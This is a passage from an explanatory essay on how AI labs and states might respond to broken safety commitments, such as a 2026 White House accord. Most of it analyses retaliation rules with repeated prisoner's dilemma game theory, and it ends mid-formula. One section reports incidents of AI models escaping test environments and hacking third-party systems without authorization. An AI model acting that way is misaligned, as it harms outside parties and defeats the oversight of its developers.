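# Should AI labs or states retaliate when rivals break safety commitments?

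## What counts as a broken safety commitment, and what rivals can do about it

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made a growing number of safety commitments, which are public promises to test, safeguard, disclose, delay or refrain from something for the sake of safety. Most of these promises have no outside enforcer, so if a company or state breaks one, the response is largely up to the other parties. They can retaliate, which means penalizing a rival because they believe it has broken its word. Whether such threats preserve or undermine an agreement is an old problem in game theory and arms control. It became a practical problem for the leading American AI companies on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

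### The White House Accord

Six executives signed for their companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. President Donald Trump signed too. "Super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out, and the document's own title is plainer: "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (Frontier models are the most capable ones.)

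The text fills a single page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It will empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check it too. An independent committee of its board will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems they reveal. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

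The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, and the signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quoted him on enforcement: "They're really going to be policing each other." The accord gives them no complaints procedure or agreed sanction for doing so. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

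### Who made the promise, and who can enforce it

The accord is one of several kinds of commitment, and they differ mostly in who stands behind them.

The most detailed safety commitments are companies' own frameworks, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an early example. Because the company wrote the policy and can change it, the first enforcers are its own board and staff. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, the state's attorney general can now seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, but a rival cannot sue under that provision.

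At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, adopted the same Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. This promise is about as strong as a voluntary one gets, though each company chooses its own thresholds. The commitments gave the British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, no power to punish companies that broke them.

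A national accord adds a government that could legislate if the companies fail. Examples are the 2026 accord and its predecessor under President Biden, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in which companies promised, among other things, to have their systems tested before release. The government's leverage is weak at present because, as Duball notes, Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Secrecy can weaken a national arrangement further, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept confidential terms. The terms of the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, are confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asks the president to publish the framework.

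Safety promises between states are the weakest kind. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), so a state could hardly break it. An international body to judge violations is also unlikely to appear soon. The American delegation used the same summit to argue for "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Campaigners have drafted a much firmer treaty to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, but it remains a proposal.

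### Four events that people call a broken promise

Not every public statement is a commitment. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. That is an opinion until they attach an act or a date that rivals can hold them to.

The clear case is a plain breach, which is conduct that a commitment in force forbids. A signatory of the Seoul text would commit a plain breach if it released a model above its own risk threshold without adequate safeguards. Any dispute would mostly be about the facts.

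A missed deadline is also a breach in the strict sense, but one that can be fixed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories of the White House Accord have now agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that signs its auditor on 15 January will have broken its word but done almost no harm. Until it signs, though, it will look the same as a company that never meant to hire one. A rival that responds immediately may therefore be punishing a company for slow procurement, while a rival that waits gives a deliberate breaker more time without consequences.

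In a disputed reading, the parties agree on what happened but disagree on what the promise meant. The accord leaves plenty of room for such disputes. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, which is a fair question even though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer. The clause on hacking is even harder to interpret. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into third-party systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. If this happens again,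 the company will have broken its promise under a strict reading, in which it promised that its models would not hack anyone. Under a lenient reading, it promised only to run controls, and it will have kept that promise even though the controls failed. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over one such incident already press a version of the strict reading, arguing that the autonomous nature of the hack is not a sufficient defence. A rival that retaliates on the strict reading will think it is enforcing the accord, while a target that holds the lenient one will think the rival has attacked it without cause.

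An open revision, in which a party publicly changes a commitment before acting under the new terms, should not count as a breach. In February 2025, for instance, Google published new AI principles without its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Withdrawing the pledge did not breach it. Revisions should be treated differently partly because, if rivals punish them as severely as secret violations, a company that wants out of a commitment has good reason to choose the secret violation, which nobody may notice. A commitment that a company can revise and then immediately ignore isn't worth much, which is an argument for writing notice periods into commitments, but a revision made under the existing terms is still not a breach of them. Rivals may have good reason to respond to a revision in some other way, since it can do more damage to safety than a breach.

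### What a rival can do

An injured party that does nothing loses nothing at first, but it is worse off later if the rival keeps its advantage and others notice.

A public accusation costs little money, but the accuser has to produce evidence, which for a state may mean exposing an intelligence source. A company that accuses a competitor also invites reporters and regulators to look into its own conduct. If the charge proves false, people will be slower to believe the accuser's next one.

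Exclusion means shutting the rival out of something it values, such as shared security information or a standards group. Five signatories of the accord could stop inviting the sixth to their regular meetings, but they would then know less about what it was doing and have fewer chances to persuade it to change. An agreement among competitors to exclude one of their number can also amount to an illegal boycott under competition law. Nvidia is unusual among the signatories because it sells chips to others in the group. It could badly hurt one of them by refusing to supply it, but Nvidia would lose the sales and the customer would look for another supplier.

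Retaliation in kind means dropping the same safeguard that a rival dropped. If the rival skipped a month of testing, the retaliator skips a month too. Unlike the other responses, this can save the retaliator money, because testing and delay are expensive, so there is reason for some suspicion when a company calls it a punishment. It also puts a second unsafe system into the world. The retaliator bears part of that risk, and the public, which broke no promise, bears much of the rest. Some developers have written this option into their policies in advance through competitor clauses, which make their own safeguards depend on what rivals do.

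A separate penalty, by contrast, leaves the retaliator's safeguards in place. Exclusion is one example, and governments can impose heavier penalties, including fines and trade restrictions. A state that bans the export of advanced chips to a rival costs its own exporters revenue, has to police smuggling, and may face restrictions in return. The most extreme penalty is sabotage, meaning covert damage to a rival's models or data centres, which risks war when one state does it to another.

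### Why a threat can work

All of these responses leave someone worse off, and they come too late to prevent the breach. The case for them therefore depends mostly on whether the threat of retaliation deters breaches, and game theorists have a standard way to work that out.

The starting point is a prisoner's dilemma in which two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep or breach a safety commitment without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, using the conventional numbers from game theory.

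| | B keeps | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer that breaches while the other keeps the commitment gets 5 (the temptation, T), because it reaches the market first. If both keep the commitment, each gets 3 (the reward, R). If both breach, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). A developer that keeps the commitment alone gets 0 (the "sucker's payoff", S).

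If the two play once, each does better by breaching, whatever the other does. If its rival keeps the commitment, a player gets 5 by breaching and 3 by keeping it. If its rival breaches, it gets 1 by breaching and 0 by keeping it. So both breach and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both kept the commitment.

Repetition changes this, because a breach in one round can have consequences in later rounds. How much those consequences matter depends on the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round.

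Suppose B follows the harshest rule available: keep the commitment until A breaches it once, then breach in every round for ever. If A always keeps its word, it receives R in every round, and the discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If A breaches now, it receives T once. After that B breaches for ever, A can do no better than breach as well, and the total is

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

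Keeping the commitment is at least as good for A when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

and rearranging this gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If A breaches, it gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The threat deters A when all the later rounds together count at least as much as the present one. At δ = 0.5 they count equally, so keeping the commitment and breaching it are both worth 6. At δ = 0.8 keeping is worth 15 and breaching 9, while at δ = 0.3 keeping is worth about 4.3 and breaching about 5.4. Delaying the breach doesn't help A either, because A faces the same choice in every round.

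The threat is also credible, in a limited sense. Once each side expects the other to breach for ever, neither gains by relenting alone, because it would then get 0 instead of 1. But by punishing permanently, B loses the whole benefit of mutual restraint, since it gets 1 in each round instead of 3. The scheme makes sense only if the threat works so well that B never has to carry it out.

The threat of retaliation also depends on the race being likely to continue. If a developer gives next year's payoff 90 per cent of the weight of this year's, but sees only an even chance that the race will still be open by then, its δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low for the threat to work. A known final round is worse. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both sides breach there. Neither then has anything to lose by breaching in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every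 earlier round.

The 0.5 threshold assumes there are only two parties, with equal stakes and payoffs that never change. It also assumes that each side sees correctly what the other did, that nobody breaches by accident, that the only punishment is retaliation in kind, and that this punishment harms no outsiders. AI companies and states meet none of these conditions fully, and the remaining questions about retaliation all concern what happens when the conditions aren't met.

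## How mistakes turn retaliation into a feud

Game theorists call the threat to breach for ever after a single breach "grim trigger". The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, judged that the rule "seems like a good idea, but isn't". It works very badly when mistakes happen. If a developer following this rule wrongly concludes that its rival has skipped a safety test, it never tests again, and the rival has little reason to go on testing alone.

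The usual alternative to grim trigger is tit-for-tat, which keeps the commitment in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It answers one breach with one breach and resumes cooperation after the rival does. Because this punishment is milder, it deters breaches only if developers give more weight to future rounds. Against a tit-for-tat player, a developer can breach once and gain 2 points (5 instead of 3), then lose 3 points (0 instead of 3) by keeping the commitment while the other side retaliates. The threat deters this only if 3δ ≥ 2, so the discount factor δ must be at least 2/3, whereas grim trigger needed only 0.5. In general, as Axelrod notes, δ must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

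That calculation still assumes that nobody makes mistakes, and tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. These mistakes, called noise, make a move differ from what a party intended or from what the other side sees. In a slip, a party breaks a rule without meaning to, as when a model gets out of its test environment and into somebody else's system. In a misperception, a party complies but its rival sees a breach, or the reverse.

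### One misread act

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have promised to test their models before release. Axelrod suggests thinking of a round as the time a player needs to notice and respond to a change in the other's behaviour, which for AI developers might be one release cycle. In round 2, A runs all its tests but keeps the results confidential, and B wrongly concludes that A skipped the tests.

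| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | keeps, but B sees a breach | keeps | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | keeps | breaches | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | breaches | keeps | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | keeps | breaches | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | breaches | keeps | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, B retaliates for what it thinks was A's breach. A knows that it ran its tests, so it sees B's act as an unprovoked breach and retaliates in round 4. By then B has seen A keep the commitment in round 3 and considers the matter closed, so A's reprisal looks to B like a new offence. This is an escalation spiral, a chain of reprisals in which each side believes its own act is a justified response to the other's. Both sides follow tit-for-tat throughout. The same alternation would follow if A really had skipped its tests by accident, or if the two sides excluded each other from meetings instead of dropping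 their tests. In that second case, the public would not be exposed to untested models.

Over a long feud each side averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. B, which misread the evidence, does better than A because it collects its 5 first. From round 3 onwards B's discounted total is 5/(1 − δ²), compared with 3/(1 − δ) under continued peace, so the feud leaves B worse off only if δ is above 2/3. At δ = 0.6, B gets about 7.8 from the feud and 7.5 from peace, while A gets about 4.7 from the feud. An impatient developer may therefore have little incentive to check its evidence before it retaliates.

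The alternation lasts until either player makes another error. In each round of the feud, one player is due to breach the commitment and the other to keep it. If the player due to breach keeps it by mistake, both have kept it and the feud ends. If the player due to keep it breaches by mistake, both go on breaching, for 1 point each per round. The two errors are equally likely. The manual for the Axelrod library, a software package for simulating these games, shows an example of the second outcome on its page *Include noise*. One player errs in the fourth round, the two trade reprisals, and a second error in the eighth round leaves both breaching every time. One more error would only bring back the alternation, so returning to mutual compliance takes at least two.

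### Why rare errors are as bad as common ones in the end

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate most of the time at first, but not later, even if they rarely make mistakes.

Suppose each move comes out wrong with a small probability e, independently of all the others. A's move this round copies B's move last round, which copied A's move the round before that, and so on back to the start. At every link in this chain an error may turn "keep" into "breach" or the reverse. The chance that A keeps the commitment in round n is

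½ × [1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ],

and as n grows the second term in the brackets shrinks to nothing, which leaves one half. B's move in the same round stands at the end of a separate chain, made up of the moves that A's chain leaves out, so the two moves are independent. In the long run the players might as well be tossing two coins. The four outcomes (both keep, only A breaches, only B breaches, both breach) each come up a quarter of the time, and each player averages

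(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the same formula.

The error rate affects how long the decline takes but not where it ends. With 5 per cent errors, the chance that a player keeps the commitment falls to 67 per cent by round 10 and 56 per cent by round 20. With 1 per cent errors, it takes about 50 and 100 rounds to fall that far. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The same arithmetic holds if the players carry out their moves perfectly but misread each other at rate e. Better monitoring therefore delays the decline between two tit-for-tat players but does not prevent it.

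If two players each make errors on 1 per cent of their moves, they have an 82 per cent chance of making no errors in ten rounds, or twenty moves. So the figure of 2.25 is a poor forecast for a promise that will matter for only a few release cycles. The danger over such a short period is that one early mistake spoils every remaining round.

### Forgiving up to a third of breaches

Molander also proposed adding some unconditional generosity as a remedy. Boerlijst and colleagues credit the resulting rule, generous tit-for-tat, to him and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund. A generous player always keeps the commitment after the other side has kept it. It usually retaliates after a breach, but leaves a fixed share of breaches, q, unpunished.

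More forgiveness ends a feud sooner, but it also lets a rival gain more by breaching on purpose. To find the limit on forgiveness, we first assume that the rival is patient, with δ close to 1, and consider two ways it could take advantage.

A rival that breaches once and then complies gains T − R = 2 points in the round of the breach. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − q, and if that happens it loses R − S = 3 points. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain if 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3 if retaliation is to remove the incentive to breach.

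It can also breach in every round. It then gets 5 points whenever the generous player forgives and 1 point whenever the generous player retaliates, an average of qT + (1 − q)P = 1 + 4q. That is no better than the 3 points from mutual restraint if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The generous player has to guard against both, so the smaller number is the limit:

q ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

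At a forgiveness rate of exactly one third, a rival does equally well by keeping the commitment and by breaching it occasionally, so a careful player would forgive slightly less. It would also allow for an impatient rival, because discounting lowers the limit to 1 − 2/(3δ), where δ is the rival's discount factor. The limit is 0.26 at δ = 0.9, 0.17 at δ = 0.8 and zero at δ = 2/3, where even plain tit-for-tat only just deters. Errors also lower the limit, because some reprisals fall on rivals who did nothing and some breaches go unpunished by chance, but the effect is small. With a 5 per cent error rate, the limit for a patient rival is about 0.29.

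To see what generosity achieves, let x be the share of rounds in which a player keeps the commitment in the long run. Let p be its chance of keeping after the other side kept, and r its chance of keeping after the other side breached. In a steady state x = px + r(1 − x), which gives

x = r/(1 − p + r).

This is a special case of a formula that Szabó and Fáth give in *Evolutionary games on graphs* for any two players who respond only to each other's last move. If players slip 5 per cent of the time, a tit-for-tat player has p = 0.95 and r = 0.05, so x = 0.05/0.10 = 50 per cent. A player who forgives one third of breaches has the same p, but its probability of keeping the commitment after a breach rises to r = (1/3 × 0.95) + (2/3 × 0.05) = 0.35. So x = 0.35/0.40 = 87.5 per cent, and the average payoff rises from 2.25 to about 2.86.

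Unlike tit-for-tat players, generous players also benefit from making fewer mistakes. With a 1 per cent slip rate, two generous players cooperate 97 per cent of the time, while two tit-for-tat players still cooperate only 50 per cent of the time. Generosity works slightly better on misperceptions than on slips. If the 5 per cent error rate consists of misreadings, two generous players cooperate about 92 per cent of the time, because they forgive a third of the imaginary breaches before anyone has done any harm. In either case, the mistake and each reprisal that follows have a two-thirds chance of provoking a further reprisal, so a single mistake leads to 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2 reprisals on average.

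It is hard to imagine a trade ministry deciding by lottery whether to impose sanctions, and Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) point out in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that random factors are unpopular in public policymaking. If a penalty can vary in size, however, the ministry can get much the same effect without a lottery by always responding with two thirds of the harm it thinks it has suffered. If the other side does the same, each reprisal is smaller than the last and the feud fades. This doesn't help with an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to release a model.

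### Waiting for a second breach

A player using tit-for-two-tats follows a fixed rule instead of a lottery, retaliating only after two breaches in a row. A single slip or misperception therefore provokes no reprisal and starts no feud. If each player errs in 5 per cent of rounds, the chance that a given player errs in both of two consecutive rounds is 1 in 400. Even then, if both players follow the rule, there is only one reprisal, because the player who receives it sees a single breach and lets it pass.

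A rival that works out this rule can exploit it by breaching every other round. It never commits two breaches in a row, so it never meets retaliation. It averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points a round, more than it would get from mutual restraint, and the patient player averages (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5.

Tit-for-two-tats also works badly for promises where a single breach does most of the damage. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back, so a rival gains nothing by waiting to see whether it does so again. The rule suits small breaches that recur, such as late reports.

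### Accepting punishment for one's own slip

Generosity and patience require the victim to hold back, while contrite tit-for-tat requires the offender to. The economist Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat in 1986, and Boerlijst and colleagues set out its rules in terms of each player's standing, which is either good or bad.

A player that keeps the commitment is in good standing. A player that breaches it falls into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and the other side was not, in which case the breach counts as legitimate punishment. A contrite player breaches only when it is in good standing and the other side is not. So it punishes unprovoked breaches as a tit-for-tat player would, but accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating.

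The table follows two contrite players through each kind of error, beginning with the round in which the error happens.

| Round | A slips: A's move | A slips: B's move | B misreads A: A's move | B misreads A: B's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | breaches by accident | keeps | keeps, but B sees a breach | keeps |
| 3 | keeps | breaches | keeps | breaches |
| 4 | keeps | keeps | breaches | keeps |
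| 5 | keeps | keeps | keeps | breaches |

Contrition repairs a slip but not a misperception, even though round 3 looks the same in both cases: B punishes and A keeps its word. After a slip, A knows that it was in the wrong, so it regards B's breach as fair and the matter ends there. After B's misreading, A knows that it did nothing wrong, so by the rules of standing B has committed an unprovoked breach, and A punishes it in round 4. B thinks its own breach was a legitimate punishment and takes A's reply for a new offence. They are then back in the feud of two tit-for-tat players, at 2.5 points each.

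Contrition works very well for accidental breaches. A mistake leads to only one round of punishment, and a deliberate cheat gains nothing because a contrite player punishes every unprovoked breach it sees. Only the side that made the mistake has to be contrite. If a contrite player slips against a plain tit-for-tat player, it keeps the commitment while its rival retaliates once, and the rival then copies that cooperation in the next round. If the tit-for-tat player slips, it answers the punishment with another breach and the feud begins.

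Contrition also requires a developer to know that it made a mistake. A developer whose model broke into another company's system without anyone noticing will believe that it kept its promise. It will feel wronged when a rival retaliates, so the slip has the same effect as a misperception. Disputes over what a promise means cause the same problem. A company that reads the White House Accord's clause on hacking leniently will think it has nothing to be contrite about when one of its models escapes. Shared incident reports and agreed definitions would therefore do more to make contrition possible than goodwill would.

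Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and a rule called Pavlov, and judged contrition the best when the other players had also adapted to noise. The noise in their study consisted of random errors in carrying out a choice, so their result is good evidence about such errors but little evidence about rivals who misread each other.

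### Repeating what paid and changing what didn't

Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) is the least like tit-for-tat of these rules. A player repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. The player therefore keeps the commitment if both sides did the same thing in the previous round, and breaches otherwise. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) brought the rule to prominence with evolutionary simulations.

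Suppose both players repeat a move that scored well and switch after one that scored badly. If A breaches by mistake while B keeps the commitment, A gets 5 points and B gets 0. In the next round, A breaches again because the breach scored well, and B switches to breaching. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back, and cooperation resumes in the following round.

A misperception takes one round longer to correct. B wrongly sees a breach, thinks it has earned 0 points, and breaches in the next round while A keeps the commitment. That earns B 5 points and A none, so B breaches again and A switches to breaching. Each then earns 1 point, so both return to keeping the commitment. Boerlijst and colleagues trace the same sequence and conclude that the rule is immune to misperception, meaning that the players quickly correct the error.

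The trouble is what a deliberate breaker can do. After one breach, a win-stay, lose-shift player retaliates. If the breaker simply breaches again, both get 1, and the retaliator goes back to keeping the commitment, ready for the next breach. Over the two rounds the breaker collects T + δP, where an honest player would have collected R + δR. So the rule resists exploitation only if

T + δP < R + δR, or equivalently δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

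With the standard payoffs, this condition is 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which no discount factor can meet because δ would have to be greater than 1. If the players don't discount the future at all, both sides equal 6 points. A rival that breaches in every round then alternates between 5 points and 1, averaging 3, the same as it would get by being honest, while its victim averages half a point. With any discounting, the rival does strictly better by cheating. Boerlijst and colleagues also find that the rule stops being stable when T reaches 5. If T were 4, any δ above 0.5 would be enough.

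This is a serious objection in an AI race, where the gain from getting ahead may be large compared with the benefit of mutual restraint. There are two other objections. The first is that a win-stay, lose-shift player that breaches by mistake and goes unpunished keeps breaching, because it gained from the breach. Yi and colleagues give an example in which such a player meets a tit-for-two-tats player and the pair repeat a four-round cycle. The first player breaches in three of the four rounds and scores 11 points to the other's 6. The second objection is specific to safety. Even when the rule restores cooperation, both sides first drop their safeguards for a round.

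### The repairs compared

Recovery time in this table is the number of rounds after the error in which at least one side breaches, assuming that both sides use the same rule and make no further errors.

| Rule | Response to one breach | Recovery from a slip | Recovery from a misperception | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | breaches once | none without another error | none without another error | any mistake starts a feud |
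| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one third | breaches with probability 2/3 | 2 rounds on average | 2 rounds on average | forgives deliberate breaches as often as accidents |
| Tit-for-two-tats | none | immediate | immediate | a rival can breach every other round for free |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | breaches once, unless the breach was a fair punishment | 1 round | none without another error | needs both sides to agree on who broke the rule |
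| Win-stay, lose-shift | breaches until a round in which both sides make the same move | 1 round | 2 rounds | a persistent breaker does at least as well as an honest player |

The best rule therefore depends partly on which errors are likely. Where companies report their own incidents promptly, most errors that reach a rival will be slips that both sides acknowledge, and contrition sacrifices little and is hard to exploit. Between states that hide their most capable systems from each other, misperception is the greater worry, and contrition would do little about it. Some generosity is safer there, if the other side cares enough about the future to be deterred even when violations are occasionally forgiven.

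### Rules that remember more

All of these rules look back one or two rounds. Later researchers have tried to do better with more memory.

Yi and colleagues searched all 65,536 fixed rules that depend on the last two rounds for ones that restore cooperation after a slip, can't be exploited repeatedly, and don't drift into unconditional cooperation. The rule they chose plays tit-for-tat until the player notices its own slip. It then does the opposite of whatever the other side did last, until cooperation returns or the other side breaches twice in a row while the player keeps its word. If A slips, A breaches again in the next round while B retaliates. A then keeps the commitment while B retaliates once more, and in the round after that both keep it. A rival can't trigger this repair on purpose, because only the player's own slip sets it off. But A has to follow an accidental breach with a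 deliberate one, which a developer that had just skipped a safety test by mistake would find very hard to explain. The rule is also slow to recover when one side misperceives what the other did. Recovery can take on the order of 1/e rounds, where e is the error rate, or about a hundred rounds with 1 per cent errors.

Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the whole record instead. His player begins with tit-for-tat and counts how often the other side breaches after the player has kept the commitment. Once the player has kept it at least five times, it forgives every breach as long as the count is less than two standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. With 5 per cent errors and 100 rounds in which the player kept the commitment, noise would produce 5 breaches on average, and the player tolerates up to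 9. A cheat can hide a few deliberate breaches inside this margin, but the margin grows more slowly than the record, so the share of rounds in which it can cheat without retaliation shrinks towards zero.

This rule is closer to how a sensible regulator would treat a company with a long history, but it requires a good estimate of the error rate and many rounds. While the player expects less than one accidental breach in total, the rule amounts to forgiving two breaches, whatever their cause. With a 5 per cent error rate, that phase lasts for almost the first twenty kept rounds. AI developers who respond to each other once per release cycle could take years to get through it.

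## Which retaliators do well in simulations and experiments

The comparisons so far mostly matched each rule against copies of itself. A developer can't choose its rivals' rules, so it also needs to know how a rule does against cheats and grudge-holders. Researchers have studied this with computer programs and with people playing for money. In their studies, "cooperate" corresponds to keeping the commitment and "defect" to breaching it.

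### Axelrod's tournament, run again

In 1980 Axelrod published the results of two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as above. Each program played against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63.

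Those two wins made tit-for-tat famous, but Axelrod ran the second tournament only once, with five matches for each pair, and some of the programs made random choices. Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the entrants' original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times to find out how much luck had affected the result (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won about 31 per cent. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of mutual defection and of alternating reprisals. Every 25 moves it also checks whether the other side is defecting so often, or so randomly, that cooperation is pointless.

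The other entries suited tit-for-tat, because entrants knew it had won the first tournament and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves. Knight and colleagues then added every combination of up to four newer strategies from a library of 209. Tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of these tournaments, depending on how many strategies joined. It lost its lead when all 272 programs played together. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place, and 11 of the 15 strategies above it had been trained by computer rather than designed by a person. The new winners cooperated with each other and seem to have exploited weaker programs.

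Mistakes also changed the ranking. When the computer reversed 1 per cent of moves among the original 63 programs, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. The winner cooperated only 61 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues say this test is a little unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have planned for errors if the rules had included them. Matches averaged 151 moves, so even a 1 per cent error rate meant about three mistakes per match between the two players.

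A program's tournament score is its total against all opponents, including programs that are easy to exploit. Few AI companies are likely to be that naive, so this result doesn't show that developers should cooperate slightly less than their rivals.

### When successful rules spread

In a tournament, a program that loses badly still counts as much as any other opponent. Evolutionary simulations change this by letting the losers die out. The simulation starts with a population in which each rule has a certain share. The players meet, and each rule earns an average score that depends on which other rules are common. Rules that score above the population's average gain share, the others lose it, and the process repeats. In the most common version, the share xᵢ of rule i changes at the rate

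xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄),

where fᵢ is the rule's average score and f̄ is the average over the whole population. Many simulations also add mutation, a trickle of new or returning rules. When the players represent people or companies, a growing share stands for imitation.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues ran this process with 26 simple rules in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). Players took turns to move, 100 times each. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other side 3. Five per cent of moves went wrong, and players did not notice their own mistakes, so contrition was impossible. The rule called Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, even if the other side has gone on defecting. From 10,000 random starting mixtures, 77 per cent of populations settled into a cooperative mixture that was 83 per cent Forgiver. Another 18 per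 cent ended up with grim trigger and 5 per cent with players who always defect.

Some of the scores from that study help explain the result. Each row gives a rule's total points against the opponent named at the top.

| | Against always-defect | Against Forgiver | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 10.0 | 148.4 | 24.8 |
| Forgiver | −36.1 | 174.8 | 163.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5.1 | 178.1 | 104.5 |

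Forgiver does badly among defectors because it keeps offering them cooperation. Suppose a population contains only these two rules and Forgiver's share is x. Forgiver gains ground only if

174.8x − 36.1(1 − x) > 148.4x + 10(1 − x),

which means that x must be above 64 per cent. The same calculation for tit-for-tat gives a threshold of only 6 per cent, so a few strict retaliators can take over a population of defectors. But once they are common, their feuds with each other hold them down to 104.5 points, while Forgiver gets 163.5 against them and spreads. If only those two rules remained, the population would settle at about 95 per cent Forgiver and 5 per cent tit-for-tat. So the best amount of forgiveness depends on the company a player keeps. Where most others cheat, it pays to be strict, and where most others reciprocate, it pays to forgive.

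More frequent errors make forgiveness more necessary, but they also make it harder for cooperation to get started. If the game goes on indefinitely, a population of Forgivers can keep out defectors only if

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε),

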